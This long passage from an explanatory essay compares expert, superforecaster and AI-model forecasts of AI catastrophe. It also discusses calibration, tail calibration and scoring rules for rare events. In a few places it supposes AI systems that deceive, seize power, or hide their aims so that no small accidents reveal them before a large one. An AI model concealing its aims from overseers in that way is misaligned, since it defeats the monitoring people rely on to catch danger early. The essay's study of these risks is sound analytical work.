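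The tournament's follow-up survey had shown a similar pattern. Assuming that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, superforecasters put the probability of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. The experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but only a little over twice for 2200. Much of the disagreement in both studies was therefore about whether a disaster would happen this century or later.

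The rest came from general assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that things usually change slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics first wanted to see an AI system seize power in some small way.

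### Slow progress and rapid progress

The institute now asks similar questions of a larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, which superforecasters and members of the public also answer. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes. It used the same threshold as the tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

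*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also reports panellists' answers under two hypothetical scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
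| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these were one person's credences and the two scenarios were the only possibilities, the weight w on rapid progress would have to satisfy w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.08% = 0.3%, so w would be about 24%. The same calculation gives 25% for the 2050 column and 37.5% for the 2100 column. Medians can break this rule even when every panellist follows it, so the mismatch does not show that any panellist was incoherent. Panellists could also have had a scenario between the two in mind.

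In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. This figure does not confirm the 24%, because it is not a probability that the rapid scenario will happen. Someone certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" could still think it almost impossible that the description would be true. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities and corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

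The panel's figures describe what experts would expect if they learned that AI progress had been slow, whatever the reason. The fivefold gap between the slow and rapid worlds in 2050 therefore also doesn't measure how much risk governments would remove by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because of a war or an economic collapse, which bring dangers of their own, or because careful governments had intervened, which would lower the risk in other ways too.

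In the same survey, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, but they were more pessimistic than experts about an event of this size. Their lower concern about extinction seems to come from doubt that a large accident would grow into a disaster for the whole species, rather than from a belief that AI is harmless.

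### Twenty-four risks at once

The Delphi study of 2025 gives much higher numbers. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and included professors, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. Saeri and colleagues had them judge only the risks they knew about. For each risk, the experts spread the probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

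Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks were estimated to have at least a 10% chance of causing harm at that level. The highest mean estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Under "pragmatic" and affordable precautions, the estimates for both risks fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

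If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues and MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) both warn against this calculation because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every category described the same few disasters, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The study did not collect data that would show where the true figure lies between 21.5% and 85%.

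Harms grouped at the same level are not equally severe either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide authoritarian regime nobody could remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, the death toll that marks the same level. Two experts could both have said 20% about quite different futures, one thinking mainly of economic harm and the other of harm to democracy.

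### Four models and a median

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the plain median of the four.

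The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the results of 10 September. The median AI forecast for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity and has AI as its immediate cause was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For such a catastrophe from any cause, the median was 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. If the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is spread evenly over the years in each period, the forecasts imply that it is highest between 2031 and 2050, at about 0.3% a year, compared with 0.01% in the first year and about 0.13% a year in the second half of the century.

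For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12% and neither can be lower than 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them. The arithmetic mean of all four was 5.25%. If Opus 5's forecast had been one in a million, the median would still have been 6%.

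Agreement among the other three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they learned from much of the same writing about AI risk. They may also find the same pages when they search, including earlier expert surveys.

The institute also has the models forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months, and then forecast the risks assuming a higher or lower score. When a model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. These conditional forecasts are the least trustworthy part of the exercise. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier, they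 did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers thought the AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters.

The weekly runs have already produced a change. In *The problem with P(doom)*, published in the Financial Times on 23 September, Harford (2026) gave the AI forecasters' probability of AI catastrophe as below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, while their figure for catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was still 8.5%. If the 2050 figure for AI really fell from 6% to below 5% in under two weeks, it is hard to name an event in that time that would justify the drop. Different searches by the models, or a change in which models took part, could produce it without any news.

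### The same threshold

These studies disagree less when they forecast the same outcome. Four groups have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, Longitudinal Panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
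| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about six for 2100 and by much more for 2030. The 2026 experts were less worried than the 2022 experts, though AI had improved enormously in the meantime. The two panels were different people, chosen in different ways, so this does not show that experts became less worried. The 2026 panel's 0.3% covers only the four and a half years left before the end of 2030, while the 2022 panel's 0.35% covered more than eight. Per year, the later estimate is about one and a half times the earlier one.

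Changing the threshold for a catastrophe can affect a forecast more than changing the forecaster. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 2% to one with more than 800 million deaths. The same people answered both questions in the same weeks. The institute's announcement of its AI forecasts also compares probabilities of different events. It sets Dario Amodei's 25% next to the experts' 2% for a catastrophe and describes his figure as a chance of human extinction, but his figure was for a broader disaster to civilisation.

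Forecasts of what seems to be the same danger can cover different periods and causes. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the biosecurity specialists' 0.3% and 1.5% were yearly probabilities for 2028, and they covered human-caused epidemics, with or without help from AI. At a constant rate, 0.3% a year comes to 1.5% over five years, and 1.5% a year comes to 7.3%.

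### Whether 21.5% and 62% can both be right

The Delphi study and the Longitudinal Panel use different definitions, but the definitions overlap enough to check one study's probabilities against the other's. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is above the panel's 50, and both use $100 billion for financial harm. Any single-event AI catastrophe in the Delphi study that is defined by deaths or financial loss would therefore also count as a major harm event for the panel. So the panel's probability has to be at least as high as the Delphi study's for the same period.

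The panel's 62% is for the end of 2050. But the experts also said that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying gives

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155,

or about 15.5%. This is only approximate, since it multiplies two medians. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, by late 2030. On the face of it, the narrower event has the higher probability, which no coherent person could accept.

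Several differences can resolve the contradiction. Some of the Delphi study's 21.5% covers harms that the panel's question leaves out, such as the loss of democracy, or losses that build up through thousands of small frauds. The Delphi figure also applies only if nobody takes new precautions, whereas the panel made no such assumption. With pragmatic precautions the figure is 12%, which is below 15.5%. The Delphi study also reports means, while the panel reports medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%, so the two studies could differ even if the same people had answered both.

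The Delphi study and the panel can both be right only if the 24 risks overlap heavily. Suppose half of each Delphi figure is for intangible or gradual harm. Eighteen independent risks of 5% would still give a 60% chance of at least one countable disaster by 2030, about four times what the panel implies. If the panel's figure is right, either the 18 risks mostly describe the same few disasters or the Delphi experts' probabilities were far too high.

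The biological figures suggest that excessive worry may account for part of the difference. Even with the AI abilities that raise the risk fivefold, the biosecurity specialists' estimate is 7.3% over five years for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the Delphi study's threshold. Epidemics could therefore account for at most about a third of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The rest would have to come from cyberattacks, other kinds of weapons or harm that is hard to count. That is possible, since a single bad cyberattack could cost $100 billion, but it means that the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

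### What remains is belief

Some disagreements remain after every adjustment. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction through AI within a decade above 10%. The panel's experts gave 2% to a much broader event, with 14 more years for it to happen. Different views of how soon powerful AI will arrive may explain part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. But even in the rapid world, where AI matches the best humans by 2030, the experts gave the broader event only a 5% chance by 2050. At least half of Hubinger's figure must therefore come from a different view of what such systems would do or how well people would respond.

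Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This dispute is narrower than the one over p(doom), and the history of how governments have reacted to accidents is directly relevant to it.

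The panel answered in early summer, and the AI forecasts above date from September. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the alarm that followed among people who already feared AI. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board and speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought some of the evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

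Christiano's view was an outlier even among people worried about AI, and Mother Jones points out that the community is small. Cotra and Christiano are married to each other, so their warnings may not be fully independent. Anthropic also withheld the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, so outsiders can't judge how much to change their own estimates. Christiano did not say how many deaths would count as "very large numbers". If he meant 50,000, the AI models' 0.01% for the next 12 months does not contradict his warning, because their question was about the deaths of more than 800 million people.

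## Checking calibration when the event almost never happens

A year without an AI catastrophe would be consistent with both the AI models' forecast of 0.01% and a forecast of 10%, under which about nine in ten such years would pass safely. We can learn very little about one probability from one outcome, so people who check forecasters usually look at many forecasts together.

The usual standard for probability forecasts is calibration, which *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long enough run, it rains on about 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain near 30%, and the same holds for every other probability they give. Experienced weather forecasters come close. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. Where it rains on one day in five, someone who says 20% every morning is perfectly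 calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### Counting the questions

To find out how often supposed 1% events happen, a checker first has to see some. If n independent events each have probability p, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this to reach 95%,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| True probability of each event | Independent questions needed |
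|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a forecast probability is too high takes about 3 divided by that probability in independent cases, none of which produce the event. This is the same rule that gave the upper bound on the yearly risk of nuclear war, solved for the number of cases instead of the probability.

Seeing one event is a poor check on calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 299 independent events. If the forecasts are right, about three events should happen, and the chance that exactly one happens is about 15%. If the true probability of each event is only 0.1%, the chance of exactly one is about 22%. These chances are so close that seeing exactly one event would hardly show whether the forecasts were ten times too high.

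Independent questions are also hard to find. Asking separately whether an AI disaster will strike each of 195 countries adds little independent evidence, because largely the same AI systems operate in all of them.

Calibrating a predictor more precisely takes far more data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of examples needed to build a calibrated predictor grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable average calibration error. It grows as 1/ε³ if the predictor must also be calibrated within each of many groups. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many examples in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second.

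A good average can also hide a large error. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) points out that the worst error may be in a range of forecasts too rare for any practical sample to reveal it. A forecaster who is excellent on 1,000 questions about elections and inflation, but gives probabilities a hundred times too low on two questions about extinction, will still have an excellent overall record.

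### Why coherent forecasters trust themselves

Dawid's main result concerns what a coherent forecaster must believe about their own record. Imagine someone who forecasts rain every day and learns each result before making the next forecast. A checker picks out days by any rule that doesn't use the result itself, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after a wet day". Write π_k for the average forecast on the days picked up to day k, and p_k for the share of them on which it rained. Dawid proved that, by the forecaster's own probabilities, it is certain that

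p_k − π_k → 0

as long as the picked days never run out. The forecaster regards every forecast as a fair bet. Whatever has happened so far, they expect the next error (the outcome minus the forecast) to average zero, so they expect the errors to cancel like wins and losses in a fair game.

Dawid thought this was bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and after 100 days the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 80 times. An onlooker would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But the forecaster's probabilities already take account of all earlier days, so a coherent forecaster has to regard the run as bad luck, with a chance of about one in 1.8 billion, and treat the next day as another even bet. Dawid thought a sensible person would correct for the past errors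 anyway, even though doing so would be incoherent.

The theorem also requires the forecaster to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, though real people often are. As with Huang's 0%, no evidence could change that probability. Dawid wondered whether some prior might stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none does.

Expecting to be well calibrated is therefore not evidence of good calibration. Two coherent people could forecast the same long series of events, one always saying 1% and the other always saying 20%. Each would be certain that the frequency will match their own number, but at most one of them can be right. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but would be wrong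 within days.

Kadane also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has decided in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery. Nobody can do that, so a limited forecaster can doubt their own calibration and has good reason to. The theorem is even less reassuring about forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the forecaster gets no results along the way.

One could instead define calibration without reference to frequencies. *The calibration question* (1984) treats it as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and by that definition every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and the sceptics' 0.12% could then both come from well-calibrated people, so calibration would not help anyone choose between them.

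### Extreme rain

Weather forecasters face a milder version of the problem, because fairly heavy rain is common enough to count. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for extreme outcomes alone. Their forecasts are whole distributions, in which F(y) is the forecast probability that the amount will be y or less. The checker chooses a high threshold t and first compares how often the amount exceeds it with how often the forecasts implied it would:

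occurrence ratio = (number of cases above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

The checker then looks at how far above t the amounts went. For each amount y above t,

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

is the probability the forecast gave to a smaller excess, assuming that the amount would exceed t at all. If a forecast put 10% on more than 15 mm of rain and 4% on more than 20 mm, and 20 mm fell, then z = (0.96 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.6. The forecasts are tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the largest possible amount, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1.

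Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe. A standard statistical correction gave forecasts that were well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for heavy rain, because it assumed a distribution with too thin a tail. A correction with a thicker tail did well both overall and for heavy rain. Yet the thin-tailed correction was about 1% more accurate by the usual overall measure, so a flood agency using that measure would have chosen the worse forecasts of heavy rain.

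The uncorrected forecasts came from 51 computer simulations of the next day's weather. Taken literally, they gave zero probability to anything wetter than the wettest simulation. Someone who imagines ten futures, finds no disaster among them and answers 0% makes the same mistake.

In the rain study, roughly 400 cases exceeded the highest threshold, 15 mm. The method breaks down when no case does. Suppose forecasters give a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent accidents that would kill more than a million people, and none happens. Even if every forecast was exactly right, there was about a 90% chance of this result. But the forecasts add up to 0.1, so the occurrence ratio is 0 instead of 1, which makes them look like gross overestimates. The values of z cannot be computed, since they exist only for cases above the threshold. Lowering the threshold brings in more cases, but they are less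 like the ones that matter.

### Forecasts that no tester can refute

Computer scientists have proposed a standard that does not require anyone to know the true probabilities. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider a predictor that gives each patient a probability of surviving for five years. One file holds the patients' real outcomes. In another, a computer has drawn each patient's outcome at random, using the predictor's probability. A tester is a program that looks at a patient and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of testers if, for every tester A in the class,

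|P(A answers 1 on a real outcome) − P(A answers 1 on a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

Because the testers have limited computing power, the idea is useful for limited forecasters. Suppose it is already fixed which half of the patients will survive and which half will die, but no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes, although an ideal predictor with enough computing power would give each patient a probability of 0 or 1. Giving each digit a probability of 1/10 at a remote decimal place of pi is defensible for the same reason.

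The standard gets stricter as the testers learn more about the predictor. They may see only patients and outcomes, see the stated probabilities as well, ask the predictor about patients who aren't in the file, or read its code. When they see the probabilities, passing is essentially the same as being calibrated within every group of patients the testers can pick out. If they can also ask questions, they can run much more powerful tests, and Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-scoring software should have at least this access. Testers could easily put thousands of invented questions to an AI forecaster, but not to a panel of experts.

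Passing a test does not show that a predictor is right. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would detect. According to a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which they also describe, if any forecaster who gives the true probabilities would very probably pass a test, then an algorithm can pass it at least as reliably as such a forecaster would in the worst case, whatever outcomes occur.

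The tolerance ε can be too large to distinguish between predictors of rare events. Suppose an event happens in one case in 1,000 and ε is 1%. A predictor that assigns 0% to every case passes every test, however powerful, because its simulated outcomes differ from the real ones in only one case in 1,000. A predictor that always assigns 1% passes too. To separate them, ε would have to be smaller than the probability in dispute, which requires far more cases. If the records contain no positive case, a flat 0% matches them perfectly. The definition also assumes that the cases come from a population, and there is no population of superintelligences.

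### The tournament's first 38 answers

Nobody can check long-range forecasts of catastrophe directly, so an obvious substitute is the forecaster's record on questions that have been answered. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the tournament's third percentile.

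The researchers then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. With 38 questions, luck affects accuracy a good deal and could hide a modest correlation. Still, these data give no support for using track records to settle the argument about p(doom).

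Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. This is weaker evidence of error than it was earlier. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a forecaster who always predicts no change is right about a rare disaster every year until it happens. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

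Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
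| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise at 2.3% would not show poor calibration, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain by chance. If each group's probabilities for the four results are multiplied together, the results were about 65 times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent, when faster progress than either group expected probably contributed to all four. Each result on its own favours the specialists by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7.

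The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the specialists were not better forecasters in general. The errors about AI still matter for the long-range estimates, because the 2026 panel's experts thought the risk by 2050 was five times as high if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow.

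According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress every year since. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year, and it solved one. But some experts Alexander spoke to doubted that AI forecasts are unusually bad.

### AI forecasters catch up

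AI forecasters now have a record of their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, using some questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and others taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters were still ahead. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

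In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus also matches a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within the range of chance, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

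Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared ForecastBench's forecasters with those prices and found none that beat them, after correcting for the number tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On ordinary questions the parity looks real, but part of it may come from a shared ability to read market prices well, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no well-informed market price to read.

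ForecastBench also cannot test very small probabilities. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons. Checking a probability of 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent questions about events that unlikely.

Contests may encourage habits that worsen forecasts of rare events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that 38% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 contest capped how extreme their probabilities could be, and that winners with a cap tended to score better. The likely reason is that one misread question answered with near-certainty can erase a season's gains, while a correct extreme forecast adds little to the score. But a bot that never goes below 1% would put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 1% or more, at least a hundred times the AI models'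 0.01%, and its contest record would not show which figure was better.

AI forecasters could help with the shortage of questions. They can answer tens of thousands of questions about rare events that recur, such as dam failures or explosions at chemical plants, more than any human panel would have time for. Comparing their forecasts with the outcomes would show whether events they give a 0.1% chance happen about 0.1% of the time, although they might be well calibrated about dams and not about AI.

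### Smaller events as a partial check

Another way to get more cases is to forecast smaller events that would have to come first. If a catastrophe cannot happen without some precursor, then

P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) × P(catastrophe | precursor).

Suppose a forecaster gives a precursor a 20% chance, and a catastrophe a 5% chance if the precursor happens, for a combined probability of 1%. At 20%, 14 independent forecasts are enough to be 95% sure of seeing at least one event, compared with 299 at 1%. However, the precursors check only the 20%. The 5% could really be 0.5% or 50%, and the record of precursors would look the same.

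Statisticians often estimate the second factor by extrapolation. Under fairly broad conditions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow a standard family of curves, which for some quantities amounts to a power law. Suppose that of all disasters killing more than 1,000 people, the share killing more than y is (1,000 / y)^a. With a = 0.5, about one in 900 would kill more than 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. With a = 0.7, about one in 13,600 would. Data from a dozen disasters could not show which value was right, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 15. Extrapolation can fail even with much more data. The first correction to the rain forecasts was based on 20 years of past forecasts at each station and still got the heavy rain wrong.

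The link between small and large AI accidents may not be stable. A small accident might frighten governments into preventing a large one. An AI system able to hide its aims might cause no small accidents before a large one, so their absence would be poor evidence of safety. There seems to be no study of how well minor AI incidents predict major ones, and there could hardly be one yet, because no major AI catastrophe has occurred.

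The closest available check is the search for cruxes that Hadshar describes, but its best questions would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two camps. The tournament's own questions for 2030 include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A yes would multiply the odds for the specialists' view of AI progress by nine, while a no would multiply the odds for the superforecasters' view by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09.

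## Scoring forecasts of rare events and of events no one could score

Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but an organiser who wants to rank forecasters or pay them for accuracy needs a grade for each forecast. The choice of grade matters because people who know how it works can adjust what they say. The simplest grade is the distance between the forecast q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is p then expects a penalty of

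p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

Absolute loss is the distance between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters who think an event is less than 50% likely minimize their expected loss by forecasting 0, so someone who thinks a disaster is 40% likely would do best to call it impossible. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, lists absolute loss beside two other scores that don't have this fault.

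### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared distance, (q − y)². A forecaster with credence p expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when q = p, so forecasters do best by stating their actual credence. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

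The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q rises is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

Both rules therefore favour honesty, but by very different amounts when the probability is small. For a true risk of 1%, the table shows how much worse a forecaster can expect to score by stating a different probability.

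| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 15 million | 0.0001 | 0.109 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

If the true risk of extinction is 1% and an organiser deducts $1,000 for each point of the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses on average eight cents more than one who says 1%. Saying 0%, as Huang did, or 1 in 15 million, as members of the public did, costs an extra ten cents. Saying 55% about an event with a true probability of 50% costs an extra $2.50. Forecasters who want a good Brier score should therefore spend their time on elections and inflation and hardly think about extinction. Under the logarithmic score, the extinction error matters more, because the average penalty for saying 0.1% instead of 1% is almost three times the penalty for saying 55% instead of 50%.

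Under the logarithmic score, a person who gives 0% to an event that then happens can never make up for it, however good their other forecasts are. A cap on extreme forecasts, like those on the winning Metaculus bots, prevents this but also rules out very small probabilities.

Neither score ranks forecasters of rare events reliably. If one person says 1%, another says 0.1% and nothing happens, the second gets the better result on both scores. When the true risk is 1%, the less accurate forecaster therefore wins 99 times in 100. Even over 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the worse forecaster comes first. A prize for the best score alone also encourages forecasts that are too low, since a contestant can usually win by going slightly lower than everyone else. Proper scores reward honesty only on average, and Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms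 for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this makes honesty the best policy only for people who care about their average score and not about risk.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it became famous. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use these cases to illustrate the common mistake of examining forecasts only after something terrible has happened.

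The effect on incentives follows from a short calculation. Suppose an organiser multiplies the Brier score by a if the disaster happens and by b if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence p wants to make a × p(1 − q)² + b × (1 − p)q² as small as possible, and the best report is

q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The logarithmic score gives the same formula. If a and b are equal, the best report is p. If the organiser scores only the disasters, b is zero and the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Counting disasters more heavily also distorts the answers. With a = 100 and b = 1, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%.

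Lerch and colleagues showed by simulation that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. In 10,000 random cases, one forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" took the same forecasts and added two and a half standard deviations to each. The first forecaster's mean squared error over all cases was 0.67, and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. When the outcomes were highly predictable, the better forecaster had the lower error even on the extremes, so the problem is worst where prediction is hard. In forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, the model that was best over all quarters did worse than a simple baseline when the researchers scored only the most extreme tenth.

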